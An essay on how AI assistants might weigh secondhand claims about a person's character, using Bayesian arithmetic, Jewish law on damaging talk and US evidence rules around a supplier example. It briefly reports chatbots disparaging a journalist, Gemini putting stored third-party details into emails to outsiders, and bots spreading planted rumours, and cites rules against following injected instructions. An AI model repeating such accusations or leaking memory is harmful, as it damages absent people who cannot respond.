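# How AI assistants should update on secondhand claims about someone's character

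## What a secondhand claim about character is, and where assistants meet one

A secondhand claim about someone's character is a statement about what that person is like, such as "she is honest" or "he is unreliable", that a listener gets from someone else rather than from their own observation. People often rely on such claims, as when employers ask for references or tenants warn each other about landlords. AI assistants, the chatbots and software agents that answer questions and carry out tasks for a user, now receive them too, often before reading anything the person has written. Probabilists, lawyers and moral philosophers disagree about how much a claim like this should change the assistant's reading of what that person writes.

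Suppose a user buys parts for a small workshop and tells an assistant that a colleague called one of the suppliers, Dana, a liar. An hour later, the user pastes in an email from Dana saying that a shipment left on Tuesday, and asks for a short note to a customer promising delivery by Friday. The assistant has never dealt with Dana and cannot reach the colleague, so its only evidence about Dana's character is the colleague's one-word description.

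Deciding whether to trust Dana involves several separate questions. The first is how likely the colleague's report is to be true, which depends on what the colleague saw and whether the colleague and Dana have fallen out. The second is whether the report, if true, bears on this email. Someone who lies about prices may have no reason to lie about a dispatch date that a tracking number would expose. The date can also be wrong even if Dana is honest, because the warehouse may have given Dana bad information. The assistant then has to decide what to believe about the shipment, what to do about the note, and whether to repeat the accusation to anyone. It could consistently doubt the colleague, think the accusation has little bearing on the shipment, still suggest asking for the tracking number, and leave the word "liar" out of everything it writes.

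### The terms

If the accusation began with the colleague, the colleague is its source. If the colleague heard it from a driver, the driver is the source and the colleague is a relay, someone who passed it on. The user is a relay in either case, and Dana is the person described. Relays matter because a story can lose its details as people pass it on. "Dana got a date wrong in March" can become "Dana is a liar" in two retellings, even if nobody means any harm.

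The two sentences also make different kinds of claim. The one about March describes a single act, and the assistant can ask for the order number. "Liar" describes character, a lasting disposition, which somebody along the chain has already inferred from acts, on grounds the assistant cannot inspect. To use the word as evidence against the Tuesday email, the assistant has to make a second inference, from the disposition to a new act, reasoning that Dana is a liar and so is probably lying now. This is a propensity inference, which concludes that someone did a thing on a particular occasion because they are the kind of person who does it. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is right.

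In everyday use, hearsay is a claim that someone knows only through another person's report. The legal meaning is narrower. Under Rule 801 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, hearsay is a statement that its maker does not make while testifying at the current trial and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. A committee note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) explains that a statement is not hearsay if it matters only because someone made it, since its truth is then not at issue. The colleague's remark is hearsay if someone offers it to show that Dana lies. It is also decent evidence that the colleague and Dana are on bad terms, and for that purpose it need not be true. One of the courts' reasons for caution about hearsay also applies to the assistant. *Hearsay*, by Lehman and Phelps, points out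 that a witness at trial normally swears to tell the truth, appears in person and faces cross-examination, and the colleague has done none of these for the assistant.

A prior belief is how likely the assistant thought something was before it received the report, such as a supplier's dispatch date being right. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the report by how many times more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is high if a colleague would call Dana a liar only after catching Dana in a lie. If the colleague calls every late supplier a liar, the ratio is near one, and the report should barely change the assistant's belief, whatever the prior. Corroboration is support from a second source that does not depend on the first. A buyer at another firm who had separate trouble with Dana corroborates the colleague's report, but a second colleague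 who heard the story from the first does not, however sincerely that person believes it.

People ordinarily call much of this gossip, and an assistant may be inclined to dismiss a report for that reason. Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, define gossip as talk between a speaker and a hearer about an absent subject, with content that goes beyond common knowledge and usually involves some breach of a norm. One of the examples they quote, "Pam is a liar", is Dana's case with another name. But the label is a poor guide to a report's accuracy, because its use seems to depend on the speakers' rank. James Greenslade-Yeats, a management researcher who reviewed 184 academic articles on gossip, compares two junior employees grumbling about an overbearing manager with two managers talking off the record about an underperforming employee. Both conversations fit the traditional definitions of gossip,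 yet people tend to use the word only for the first.

### Believing, acting and repeating

Jewish law on *lashon hara*, damaging talk about other people, draws unusually careful distinctions between believing a report, acting on it and passing it on. It starts from a line in the Talmud (Niddah 61a), which Yeshivat Har Etzion translates as "though one should not believe it, one should take note of it." In the accompanying story, some Galileans who were rumoured to have killed a man asked Rabbi Tarfon to hide them. He declined, citing the rule, and told them to hide themselves.

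Levy's *Halakhot of Lashon Ha-ra and Rekhilut (3)* applies the rule to a case very close to Dana's. If people say someone is dishonest, the listener may not believe the rumour but may avoid doing business with that person. Levy counts the profit the person loses as an indirect loss. The listener may not harm the person directly because of a rumour, and must show them the same ordinary decencies as before, such as giving them charity or returning their lost property. By this reasoning, the user could place the next order elsewhere but could not withhold payment for the last one. Levy traces the ban on belief to the rule that a judge may not hear one litigant while the other is absent, since the subject of a rumour is also not there to give another version.

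Can someone sensibly take precautions against something they do not believe? Commentators on Rabbi Tarfon disagreed about nearly this question. Rashi, the medieval commentator, thought that Tarfon suspected the men of murder and was afraid to protect them. The *She'iltot*, an earlier legal work, says that Tarfon did not suspect them and worried only that the authorities would punish him for sheltering wanted men. An assistant may suggest a tracking number for either kind of reason. It may do so because there is some chance that Dana is lying, too small to amount to a belief but large enough to justify a ten-second check. Or it may do so because a broken promise to a customer does harm whatever Dana is like, in which case it should have made the suggestion even without the accusation.

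CCHF's *Sefer Chofetz Chaim*, a digest of the standard modern code on the subject, permits listening for self-protection but warns that the listener should not consider the report even a "50-50 possibility". The same tradition has a story about the opposite mistake, ignoring a possible danger. Ohr Somayach's *Nidah 58* recalls Gedaliah, who heard that a man named Yishmael had taken money to assassinate him. Gedaliah refused to believe it and took no precautions, and people died. He was entitled to disbelieve the report but should still have taken precautions.

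The authorities Levy cites disagree most sharply about repeating a rumour. One commentary, the *Ma'adanei Yom Tov*, argues that a listener who may guard himself against harm must also guard others, by warning them. The Chafetz Chayim, who wrote the modern code, appears to reject this because either the unwarned person or the person described will suffer, and someone who cannot confirm the rumour has no right to choose between them.

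OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for their assistants that bear on cases like this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, allows an assistant to advise a user who is having difficulty with a peer, but never to message the peer on its own initiative. Anthropic distinguishes the people whose instructions its model Claude should follow from third parties, whose interests still count, and it does not want Claude to help anyone "make defamatory claims about real people". So the assistant need not follow Dana's instructions, but it should still consider Dana's interests. Neither company's rules settle what the assistant should privately conclude about the shipment.

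### Four routes to an assistant

An assistant most plainly meets a secondhand claim about character when a user describes someone who is not there. Researchers who study sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, work with large numbers of these accounts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes one collection, taken from a Reddit forum where people recount a quarrel from their own side and ask strangers who was in the wrong. An account can be slanted even when every statement in it is true. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes disputes over overhanging trees, loans and child custody, each told twice from the same list of facts, once for each party, whereas an assistant normally gets only one of the two versions.

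The user, however, is present to answer questions. The assistant can ask exactly what the colleague saw and when, and the user can check with the colleague. Dana cannot answer unless the user writes to Dana, so Dana's side will be considered only if the assistant raises it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tests for this by checking whether a reply mentions the other person at all and whether it suggests considering that person's point of view.

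Assistants also find secondhand claims on web pages. If the assistant searches for Dana's firm and finds an angry review, it can see where and when the review appeared and look for others, but it cannot question the reviewer. Several pages may copy one complaint. Dana may have replied under the review, or may never have seen it.

When a claim comes from training data, the text from which a model learned, the assistant doesn't even have a page to check. Krueger and Osler describe what happened to Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who in 2023 published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. The article was widely discussed online. Afterwards, friends and readers began sending Roose screenshots of other chatbots' answers to questions about him. Google's Gemini mentioned his "focus on sensationalism", and Meta's Llama 3 ended a long tirade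 with "I hate Kevin Roose". AI researchers think the online discussion probably entered the training data of these later models, though this is an inference and nobody has traced how it happened. Strangely, as far as Krueger and Osler know, no human commentator had made these accusations. If so, there was no source to question, and Roose could respond only because people happened to tell him.

Stored memory is the third route. Many assistants keep notes between conversations, sometimes without the user asking. In a help page reproduced in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT may save details without a request. Suppose a conversation about Dana in spring left the note "Dana: unreliable". When the assistant reads the note in autumn, it has no record of the colleague, the occasion or the user's mood that day. It can still ask the user, who may have forgotten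 the matter, but Dana has no way of knowing that the note exists. Such notes can also reach other people, since memories include details about third parties, such as relatives' names, and *FORGETMENOT* (2026) documents Gemini putting stored details into emails to outsiders.

The last route is through other AI agents. An assistant may hand part of a job to a subagent, a second model working under its direction, and get back a summary of suppliers with "reported to be dishonest" beside Dana's name. It can ask the subagent where the claim came from, which it can't do with a web page. But the source may well be the same angry review, and five agents that have all read one review don't corroborate each other. Krueger and Osler regard talk between bots as the more dangerous kind of AI gossip, because the social norms that restrain human gossips do not apply to it. The University of Exeter's *Feral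 AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame* reports that they also expect users to plant rumours with bots for the bots to spread. Dana has less chance to respond here than on any other route, since the whole exchange can take place without a human reading it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for material arriving by these routes mostly concern instructions. OpenAI requires its models to treat any instructions inside quoted text, files and tool outputs as information, with no authority unless someone entitled to do so grants it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has the same rule for documents, search results and the output of subagents. This protects the assistant against a web page containing an instruction to forward the user's passwords, but it does little for Dana, because "Dana is a liar" contains no instruction. An assistant can treat the claim as information,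 as both companies ask, and still not know how much weight to give it. Authority doesn't help here, since the user may give the assistant instructions and Dana may not, yet Dana is much better placed to know when the shipment left. Anthropic adds that Claude should judge its inputs by where they come from, trusting an established programming tool and doubting an unreliable website. That is sound advice about an anonymous review, but less useful when the source is a sincere colleague whom the user has known for years.

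There are three competing views on how the assistant should treat the colleague's claim. On the first, every report is evidence and should change the assistant's belief in proportion to its strength, which may be a lot or almost nothing. On the second, the assistant should exclude character evidence and hearsay, roughly as courts do, and read the Tuesday email as if the colleague had said nothing. On the third, thinking badly of people can wrong them, so the assistant needs stronger evidence to conclude that Dana lies than to conclude that a shipment is late.

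## The view that every report should count for what it shows

The case for counting every report is that ignoring relevant information makes judgments less accurate. If unreliable people attract more bad reports than reliable people, a bad report is evidence about the person described, and a listener who ignores it will judge people less accurately over time than one who gives it the right weight. A report may be weak evidence because it is hearsay, but weak evidence still calls for a small change of mind.

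An invented example shows what an assistant would lose by ignoring reports. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 suppliers are unreliable, meaning that they often make false statements, whether through dishonesty or carelessness. Reliable suppliers' statements are true 98% of the time, and unreliable suppliers' statements 70% of the time. The user's colleague speaks badly of half the unreliable suppliers and, because of misunderstandings and bad days, 5% of the reliable ones. The colleague therefore criticizes 95 suppliers, 50 of them unreliable and 45 reliable. If all 1,000 suppliers each send one email about a shipment, about 48 of the emails will be false, and about 16 of those will come from the 95 criticized suppliers. An assistant that ignored the colleague would expect only four or five false emails from them. An assistant that used the colleague's reports could catch a third of all the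 false emails by checking only those 95 shipments.

### Bayes' rule and the Tuesday shipment

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of probability in court, gives a simple version of it:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Before the report, Dana has a 10% chance of being unreliable, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The colleague's complaint is ten times as likely if Dana is unreliable (50% compared with 5%). Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds, the odds after the report, of 10 to 9, or a chance of about 53%. A favorable report is handled the same way, but its ratio is below one, so it lowers the odds that Dana is unreliable.

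People can easily misread a ratio of ten as meaning that Dana is ten times likelier to be unreliable than not. The encyclopedia describes the same mistake with blood evidence. An expert testifies that a defendant's blood matches a stain and that 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. The mistake is to conclude that there is a 95% chance the defendant left the stain. If the chance was only 1% before the test, the match raises it to about 17%, because so many other people could have matched by coincidence.

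After the complaint, there is a 47% chance that Dana is the kind of supplier whose statements are true 98% of the time, and a 53% chance that Dana is the kind whose statements are true 70% of the time. Weighting the two rates by these chances gives about an 83% chance that the shipment left on Tuesday, down from 95% before the complaint. So the assistant can think that Dana is probably unreliable and that this email is probably true. But the chance that the email is false has risen from about 5% to about 17%, which is plenty of reason to ask for a tracking number before promising a customer delivery by Friday.

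In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin call this kind of reasoning cascaded inference, because the conclusion of one step is the evidence for the next. In their example, a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene of a crime. Jurors must first judge whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there points to guilt. Schum and Martin complain that many earlier studies confused testimony about an event with the event itself. An assistant would be making the same mistake if it started from "Dana is unreliable" when it has only a colleague's word for it.

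Under these assumptions, even unreliable suppliers tell the truth 70% of the time, so no claim about Dana's character can lower belief in the shipment below 70%. Evidence about the shipment itself can push belief much lower or much higher. Suppose a courier's page shows a collection on Tuesday, and such a page would appear 95% of the time if the email were true and 2% of the time if it were false. Belief in the email would then rise above 99%, with or without the colleague's complaint.

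The 70% figure may be too low for something as easy to check as a dispatch date. If unreliable suppliers' statements about dispatch are true 90% of the time, the complaint lowers belief in the email only from 97% to 94%. The calculation also assumes that the complaint bears on the shipment only through Dana's general reliability. If the colleague was complaining about this very order, the assistant should treat the complaint as direct evidence about the shipment.

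### Relays and repeated reports

Now suppose the user never spoke to the colleague and heard about the complaint from a driver. The driver passes on a real complaint 90% of the time. When there was no complaint, the driver reports one anyway 10% of the time, perhaps after confusing Dana with another supplier. If Dana is unreliable, the chance of hearing a complaint from the driver is still 50%. If Dana is reliable, the chance is 14%, with 4.5% from real complaints and 9.5% from false reports. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 3.6, and belief in the Tuesday email ends up at about 90%.

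Only the imaginary complaints lower the ratio here. A driver who forgot one complaint in ten but never made one up would leave the ratio at ten, because forgetting lowers both chances in the same proportion. So the most important thing to know about someone who passes on a story is whether they ever tell such a story without having heard it.

Friedman (1992), in *Infinite Strands, Infinitesimally Thin*, points out that the same considerations apply again at each link of a longer chain. The results below assume that every relay is as accurate as the driver.

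| Relays between colleague and user | Likelihood ratio | Chance that Dana is unreliable | Chance that the email is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 53% | 83% |
| 1 | 3.6 | 28% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 21% | 92% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 17% | 93% |
| 6 | 1.3 | 13% | 94% |

The gap between the two chances of hearing a complaint shrinks by a fifth with each relay, from 45 percentage points to 36, then to 29. After six relays, the complaint is very weak evidence.

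*Hearsay, Double Hearsay, and Bayesian Updates*, a lawyer's forum essay, discusses a case involving a safety agency's report, which relied on a company's accident form, which relied on an informal interview with the only eyewitness. The essay proposes a stricter rule for chains like these, that courts refuse anything beyond three layers, because someone who has judged every link to be sound may be wrong about one, and one mistake is enough to spoil the estimate. The table can't account for this risk, because it takes the accuracy of each relay as given. An assistant that wrongly thought every relay was perfect would keep the ratio at ten however long the chain became. A fixed limit would protect it from that mistake, but it would sometimes make the assistant discard a long chain that was sound.

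If three buyers who each dealt with Dana separately complain, the assistant can multiply their ratios (10 × 10 × 10). It should then be about 99% sure that Dana is unreliable, and its belief in the email should fall to about 70%, the lowest it can go. If all three are repeating a story they heard from one buyer, their complaints count as one report, and belief in the email should stay at about 83%.

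Retellings can still help confirm what the colleague said. If three drivers independently say that the colleague complained about Dana, the colleague almost certainly did, and the ratio rises from 3.6 back to about 9.8. More drivers could never raise it above ten, because none of them knows whether the colleague was right.

Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent when they are not can have serious consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins, whom prosecutors accused of a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles because they matched a description of the robbers. The prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the supposed frequencies of a beard, a moustache, a blonde woman, a ponytail, an interracial couple in a car and a yellow convertible. The result was one in 12 million, and the jury convicted the couple. The Supreme Court of California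 reversed the conviction, partly because the characteristics were not independent, since men with beards often have moustaches too.

Schum and Martin found that people who weighed a large body of evidence as a whole counted redundant testimony twice and sometimes treated contradictory testimony as corroboration. People did not make these errors when they judged the same evidence one logical step at a time. The experiments were on people, so they only suggest how an assistant might err after reading five web pages about Dana. But it would be sensible for the assistant to work out where each page got its story before forming an overall impression.

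### When the source's reliability is also uncertain

The calculations so far treat the colleague's accuracy as known. But an assistant usually knows as little about the colleague as it does about Dana, so the complaint should change its opinion of both. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) describes a simple model of this that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2003. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random. The listener starts with some degree of trust in the source and revises it after each report.

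Suppose the assistant starts out 80% sure that the colleague is reliable and thinks there is a 10% chance that Dana is unreliable. In 1,000 such cases, the colleague is reliable in 800 and accuses Dana only in the 80 where Dana is unreliable. In the other 200, the colleague is guessing and accuses Dana in 100. Of the 180 accusations, 80 come from a reliable colleague, so the assistant's trust in the colleague falls from 80% to 44%. Dana is unreliable in 90 of the 180 cases, the 80 plus 10 in which the colleague guessed correctly, so the assistant's belief that Dana is unreliable rises from 10% to 50%.

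If a second colleague, independent of the first and equally trusted, also accuses Dana, the assistant's belief that Dana is unreliable rises to 90% and its trust in the first colleague returns to 80%. A third such accusation raises that trust to 88%. People seem to reason in roughly this way. In experiments by Madsen and colleagues, participants' trust in a source fell after it reported something unlikely and recovered as other sources agreed. That trust fell again when participants learned that the sources shared a background, such as having attended the same poor school.

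A shared background can make sources dependent even if neither copied the other. Suppose both colleagues learned to judge suppliers from the same manager, so that either both are reliable or both are guessing. Two accusations then make it only 65% likely that Dana is unreliable, compared with 90% for independent colleagues. An assistant could easily miss this dependence, because each colleague would truthfully say they had formed their own opinion.

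Agreement between witnesses is more convincing when their story is odd. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book, describes "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses can make a less plausible report more credible than a more plausible one. Suppose two buyers say that Dana sends photographs of empty boxes as proof of dispatch. Before hearing from them, the assistant might have given this a chance of one in 1,000. But a buyer who was making things up might hit on that particular story only, say, one time in 100. With 80% trust in each buyer, one such report raises the story's probability to 29%, and a second raises it above 99%. The vaguer charge of unreliability started out far more plausible, yet two reports brought it only to 90%. The comparison depends heavily on the buyers being independent, since one buyer copying the other would also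 explain a shared odd detail.

In this model, the assistant has no record of whether the colleague was right about other suppliers, so it judges the colleague by what it already believed about Dana. If it had started out thinking Dana was 90% likely to be unreliable, the same accusation would have raised its trust in the colleague from 80% to 88%. An assistant with a mistaken good opinion of Dana will therefore lower its trust in a truthful colleague. A few past complaints that the user can check against what happened would be much better evidence of the colleague's accuracy.

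Starting levels of trust also matter because they can drive listeners apart. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that listeners who see the same evidence can move apart because they began with different opinions of its source, even if their prior views on the question do not affect how they read the evidence. In Dana's case, correct arithmetic takes an assistant with 80% trust in the colleague from a 10% to a 50% probability that Dana is unreliable, but takes one with 10% trust only from 10% to 12%.

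### Motive and the cost of lying

A reliable source must at least know the truth and be willing to tell it. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, built a model with separate terms for a source's expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, its predictions broadly fitted people's ratings of how convincing an expert's claim was. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a carpenter who knows all about wood but may recommend the wrong kind to sell off a surplus. The colleague's complaint can be unreliable for either reason. Someone in accounts who never sees a delivery, for example, may be sincere about Dana but have little idea what happened.

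A source's motive matters because it can make a complaint more likely even when Dana is reliable. If a rival supplier would disparage an unreliable Dana 50% of the time and a reliable Dana 40% of the time, the ratio is only 1.25, and the rival's complaint is very weak evidence against Dana. But it is no reason to think better of Dana, unless rivals attack reliable competitors more often than unreliable ones.

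The risk of being caught lying has the opposite effect. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) compares human speech with the plumage of sparrows. Some sparrows have badges of feathers that signal how well they fight, and other sparrows harass or exclude a bird whose badge turns out to be misleading. People who lie likewise risk their reputation, and gossip makes the damage worse by spreading word of the lie. A colleague who accuses Dana by name, to a user who will find out the truth when the parts arrive, takes a risk that an honest person would accept more readily than a liar. This makes a false complaint less likely and so raises the ratio.

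An anonymous reviewer risks much less. So does someone who only passes a story on, because they can later deny having endorsed it. Marsili quotes Donald Trump's defence after he shared made-up crime statistics: "All it was is a retweet." Hedging also lowers the speaker's risk, though it makes the claim somewhat less persuasive. An assistant that turns "I sometimes wonder about Dana's dates" into "Dana is dishonest" replaces the colleague's hedged remark with a confident claim that the colleague chose not to stake their reputation on.

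### Objections

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the ratios. No one has counted how often this colleague speaks badly of reliable suppliers, and the 50% and 5% are made up. The Collins prosecutor's figures had no better basis, and their false precision was part of what went wrong at that trial.

Defenders of the view can answer that ignoring the complaint also requires an estimate. It assumes that the ratio is exactly one, which is hard to believe of a colleague who deals with suppliers every day. The method doesn't need exact figures either. Friedman thinks "highly probable" or "extremely improbable" will do for most purposes. He was commenting on *Hearsay From a Layperson*, in which Schum (1992) reasoned backwards from a statement to what the speaker believed and then to what happened. Friedman prefers to compare stories that run forwards, from what happened to the statement. In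 one story Dana misleads customers, and the colleague notices and says so. In the others Dana is reliable and the colleague complains anyway, after misreading a delivery slip, mixing up two suppliers in memory, resenting Dana over a price, or using "liar" loosely for someone too optimistic about dates. These are failures of perception, memory, sincerity and expression, the headings lawyers usually use to examine testimony. An assistant can judge roughly how believable each story is and ask the user about the ones that matter.

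Rough estimates are often enough to decide what to do. If the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 30, belief in the Tuesday email is between about 91% and 76%. It makes sense anywhere in that range to ask for a tracking number and to avoid telling the customer that Dana lies. The reply is weaker when the decision depends on the exact figure, as it might if the user asked whether to drop Dana. The assistant should then say that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, because choosing a number from the middle of the range would hide this.

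A second difficulty is that reports reach the assistant selectively. Friedman, following Schum, uses "testimonial bias" to mean a person's inclination to make a statement at all, which is separate from whether the statement is accurate. People may say nothing about suppliers who deliver on time. An assistant that searches the web for "Dana complaints" is also selecting reports, because the search will find a complaint if one exists.

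The reply to this view is that the assistant should ask how likely it was to hear such a report, given how the report reached it. Suppose the user asked ten buyers about Dana and mentions only that someone complained. At the rates used earlier, the chance that at least one of ten independent buyers would complain is 40% if Dana is reliable and nearly 100% if Dana is not. The ratio is about 2.5, a quarter of what it would be if the user had asked one buyer and got a complaint. If the user adds that the other nine had no complaint, the chance that Dana is unreliable drops from 10% to well under 1%. This assumes that all ten would have mentioned any grievance, so it does not apply to online reviews, which most customers never write.

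Selection is a reason to change the ratio, and the formula can account for it, but the assistant often can't find out how the selection happened. It can ask the user who else had an opinion. It usually can't ask how many satisfied customers there are for each angry reviewer, and in that case it should treat the ratio as smaller and less certain than the reviewer's tone suggests.

Malicious sources pose a harder problem, because anyone willing to supply reports can steer a listener who always updates. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) studied this with software agents that talk in pairs about who is honest. Each agent keeps something like a running count of everyone's honest and dishonest statements and seeks a good reputation for itself. Agents detect lies largely by comparing a message with what they already believe, so a liar sends the victim a slightly altered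 version of the victim's own opinion. Echo chambers developed in the simulations, and group opinions sometimes stopped changing.

These agents had limited memories and stored only compressed summaries of what they had heard. Enßlin and colleagues attribute the echo chambers and frozen opinions to the information lost this way, so a defender of the view could blame the summaries rather than the updating. That defence is of little practical help, though, because an assistant that keeps the note "Dana: unreliable" and forgets who said it is summarising in much the same way.

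Allowing for malice in advance helps more. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the source would accuse Dana whether or not the accusation were true, the ratio drops from 10 to about 3.8. If that person repeats the accusation daily, or under five different names, the repetitions should add almost nothing once the assistant recognises that they have one source. The assistant can make this correction without proving malice, as long as it treats malice as possible, and as more likely when the source is anonymous and stands to gain.

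The correction can't fully capture how the assistant's own policy affects the people who make reports. If rival suppliers learn that assistants steer orders away from anyone with a bad report, they have a new reason to accuse reliable competitors. If the share of reliable suppliers who are accused rises from 5% to 25%, the ratio falls from 10 to 2. An assistant that noticed the change could adjust and remain as accurate as the evidence allowed, although it would have trouble noticing from a single conversation. But the honest colleague's warning about Dana would then be much weaker evidence too, because a stranger reading it could no longer tell it from a rival's.

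## The view that character and hearsay should be kept out, as courts do

On this view, the colleague's remark should be kept out because listeners tend to give accusations about character more weight than they deserve, and the accused person often has no chance to answer. An assistant that took this view would read Dana's Tuesday email as if the colleague had said nothing. The obvious precedent is the courts, where common-law judges spent centuries deciding what a jury may hear about a person's past. American federal judges now follow a written code, the Federal Rules of Evidence.

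Under Rule 401 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This is close to the Bayesian view, since the evidence's likelihood ratio only has to differ from one. Rule 402 then admits relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. So when a court excludes an accusation, it often does so for a reason other than irrelevance. The precedent is useful for assistants only if that reason applies to them too.

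### Character as evidence of what someone did

Suppose the parts arrive late and the user's workshop sues Dana's firm, claiming that the shipment left on Thursday and that Dana knowingly put a false date in the email. Rule 404(a) prevents the workshop from calling the colleague to say that Dana is dishonest and therefore probably falsified this date, which is known as the propensity inference. Rule 404(b) extends the ban to past acts, so the workshop may not use the date Dana got wrong in March to show Dana's character and, from that, what Dana did this time.

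The rule still allows the workshop to use the March episode for another purpose, such as showing motive, intent, knowledge or absence of mistake. Suppose Dana says the false date was an innocent mix-up, because the tracking system marks an order as dispatched as soon as someone prints the label. If a buyer explained this to Dana in March, the episode shows what Dana knew on Tuesday without relying on Dana's character. But the jurors hear the same story either way, and some may also conclude that Dana is a liar.

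Rule 406 treats a habit differently from a trait. If Dana's firm marks every order as dispatched when it prints the label, the workshop may offer that routine as evidence that the firm did the same on Tuesday, even without corroboration. A routine predicts a specific act much better than a claim like "Dana is dishonest", which covers many possible acts. When a user describes a trait, an assistant can often identify a routine by asking what exactly Dana tends to do.

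Where a court does allow character evidence, Rule 405 generally limits it to reputation and opinion. A witness may say "in my opinion Dana is dishonest" but may not tell the story of March. The story is allowed if the other side's lawyer asks about it in cross-examination, or if Dana's character is itself in dispute, as when Dana sues over being called a liar. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Michelson v. United States* (1948) gives a practical reason for restricting direct proof of character, which is that it would raise innumerable side issues and distract the jury from the main one. An assistant can ask for an order number without causing that problem, and a story is much easier to check than an opinion, so the assistant has no reason to copy this part of the law.

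### When the person described is a witness

The ban has an exception for witnesses, and Dana's case is very close to it. If Dana testifies that the parts left on Tuesday, Rule 608 allows the colleague to testify that Dana is untruthful. The jury may then trust Dana's testimony less. The assistant is considering the same inference, from "Dana is a liar" to "this statement of Dana's may be false". Even if Dana doesn't appear, Rule 806 lets the workshop attack Dana's credibility as if Dana had testified, provided the court admits the email under an exception to the hearsay rule.

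Courts forbid character as proof of what somebody did but allow it, within limits, as a reason to doubt what somebody says, so a supporter of the second view can't simply say that courts forbid reasoning from character. The difference can be very small. "Dana is a liar, so don't rely on this email" is permissible, but "Dana is a liar, so Dana faked the date" is not, even though a juror who accepts the first is close to accepting the second.

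An assistant might borrow some limits from Rule 608. The trait has to be truthfulness, so calling Dana a liar qualifies but calling Dana disorganized does not. A lawyer may, if the judge agrees, ask Dana about a past lie during cross-examination, but may not bring in other witnesses or documents to prove the lie just to attack Dana's truthfulness. Nobody may testify that Dana is truthful until someone has attacked Dana's truthfulness. This restriction saves time in court, where no one needs to hear that each witness is honest. An assistant that copied it would favor accusations, because it would listen to a colleague's complaint at once but ignore another colleague's praise until a complaint arrived.

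A separate rule, 609, covers criminal convictions. If a witness's crime involved a dishonest act or false statement, the judge must generally admit the conviction, whatever the possible sentence. Other convictions are admissible only if the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison and the conviction passes a test that weighs its value as evidence against its prejudicial effect. Once more than ten years have passed since the conviction or the release from confinement, whichever came later, even a conviction for lying is admissible only if its value substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. By contrast, a note that says "Dana: unreliable" usually has no date or expiry.

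The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the code, wants to tighten Rule 609's limits on using past convictions against defendants who testify at their own criminal trials. For convictions that don't involve dishonesty, the conviction's value as evidence would have to *substantially* outweigh its prejudicial effect, rather than just outweigh it. The committee found that many courts had misapplied the present test by admitting convictions that resembled the crime charged. A robbery conviction is weak evidence of whether a witness tells the truth, but a jury in a robbery trial may take it as evidence that the defendant committed robbery again.

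Rule 609 has not changed yet. The *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026) recommended the amendment in September. But Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag* reports that the Judicial Conference's senior executive arm intervened and the Justice Department withdrew its support. The Supreme Court must send an amendment to Congress by May 1 of the year it takes effect, so this one could not apply before December 2027.

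Two general rules supplement all of these. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. When evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, Rule 105 requires the judge to give a limiting instruction if a party asks. In Dana's trial, the judge might tell the jurors to use the colleague's opinion only in deciding whether to believe Dana's testimony. Psychologists have tested whether jurors can do this, and the results matter for assistants too.

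### Hearsay and its exceptions

Rule 608 would let the jury hear the colleague's opinion, but only if the colleague testified. If the user repeated it in court to show that Dana lies, it would be hearsay, which Rule 802 excludes unless a statute or another rule admits it. The colleague would not have taken an oath or answered questions. The assistant gets the remark from the user, so the hearsay rule is a bigger obstacle to it than the character rule.

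The exceptions in Rules 803 and 804 mostly apply when something else partly makes up for the missing oath and questioning. A business record qualifies if someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event and the business made such records routinely, unless the other side shows that the record is untrustworthy. A warehouse's dispatch log would normally meet this test. When a speaker is unavailable, a court may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. If a warehouse worker who has since disappeared had admitted to taking money to backdate Dana's shipments, that statement might qualify, but the colleague's remark did not damage the colleague's own interests in this way.

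An exception for reputation comes closer to Dana's case. Rule 803(21) admits a person's reputation for character among their associates or in the community, which is hearsay because it consists of what people say. In *Michelson*, Justice Robert Jackson called it "the shadow his daily life has cast in his neighborhood". He quoted an older New York opinion's argument that reputation is safer to trust because it grows slowly out of many small incidents. That argument holds only if the neighbours formed their opinions separately. Jackson noted that such testimony had lost weight as people moved to cities where they might never learn a neighbour's name.

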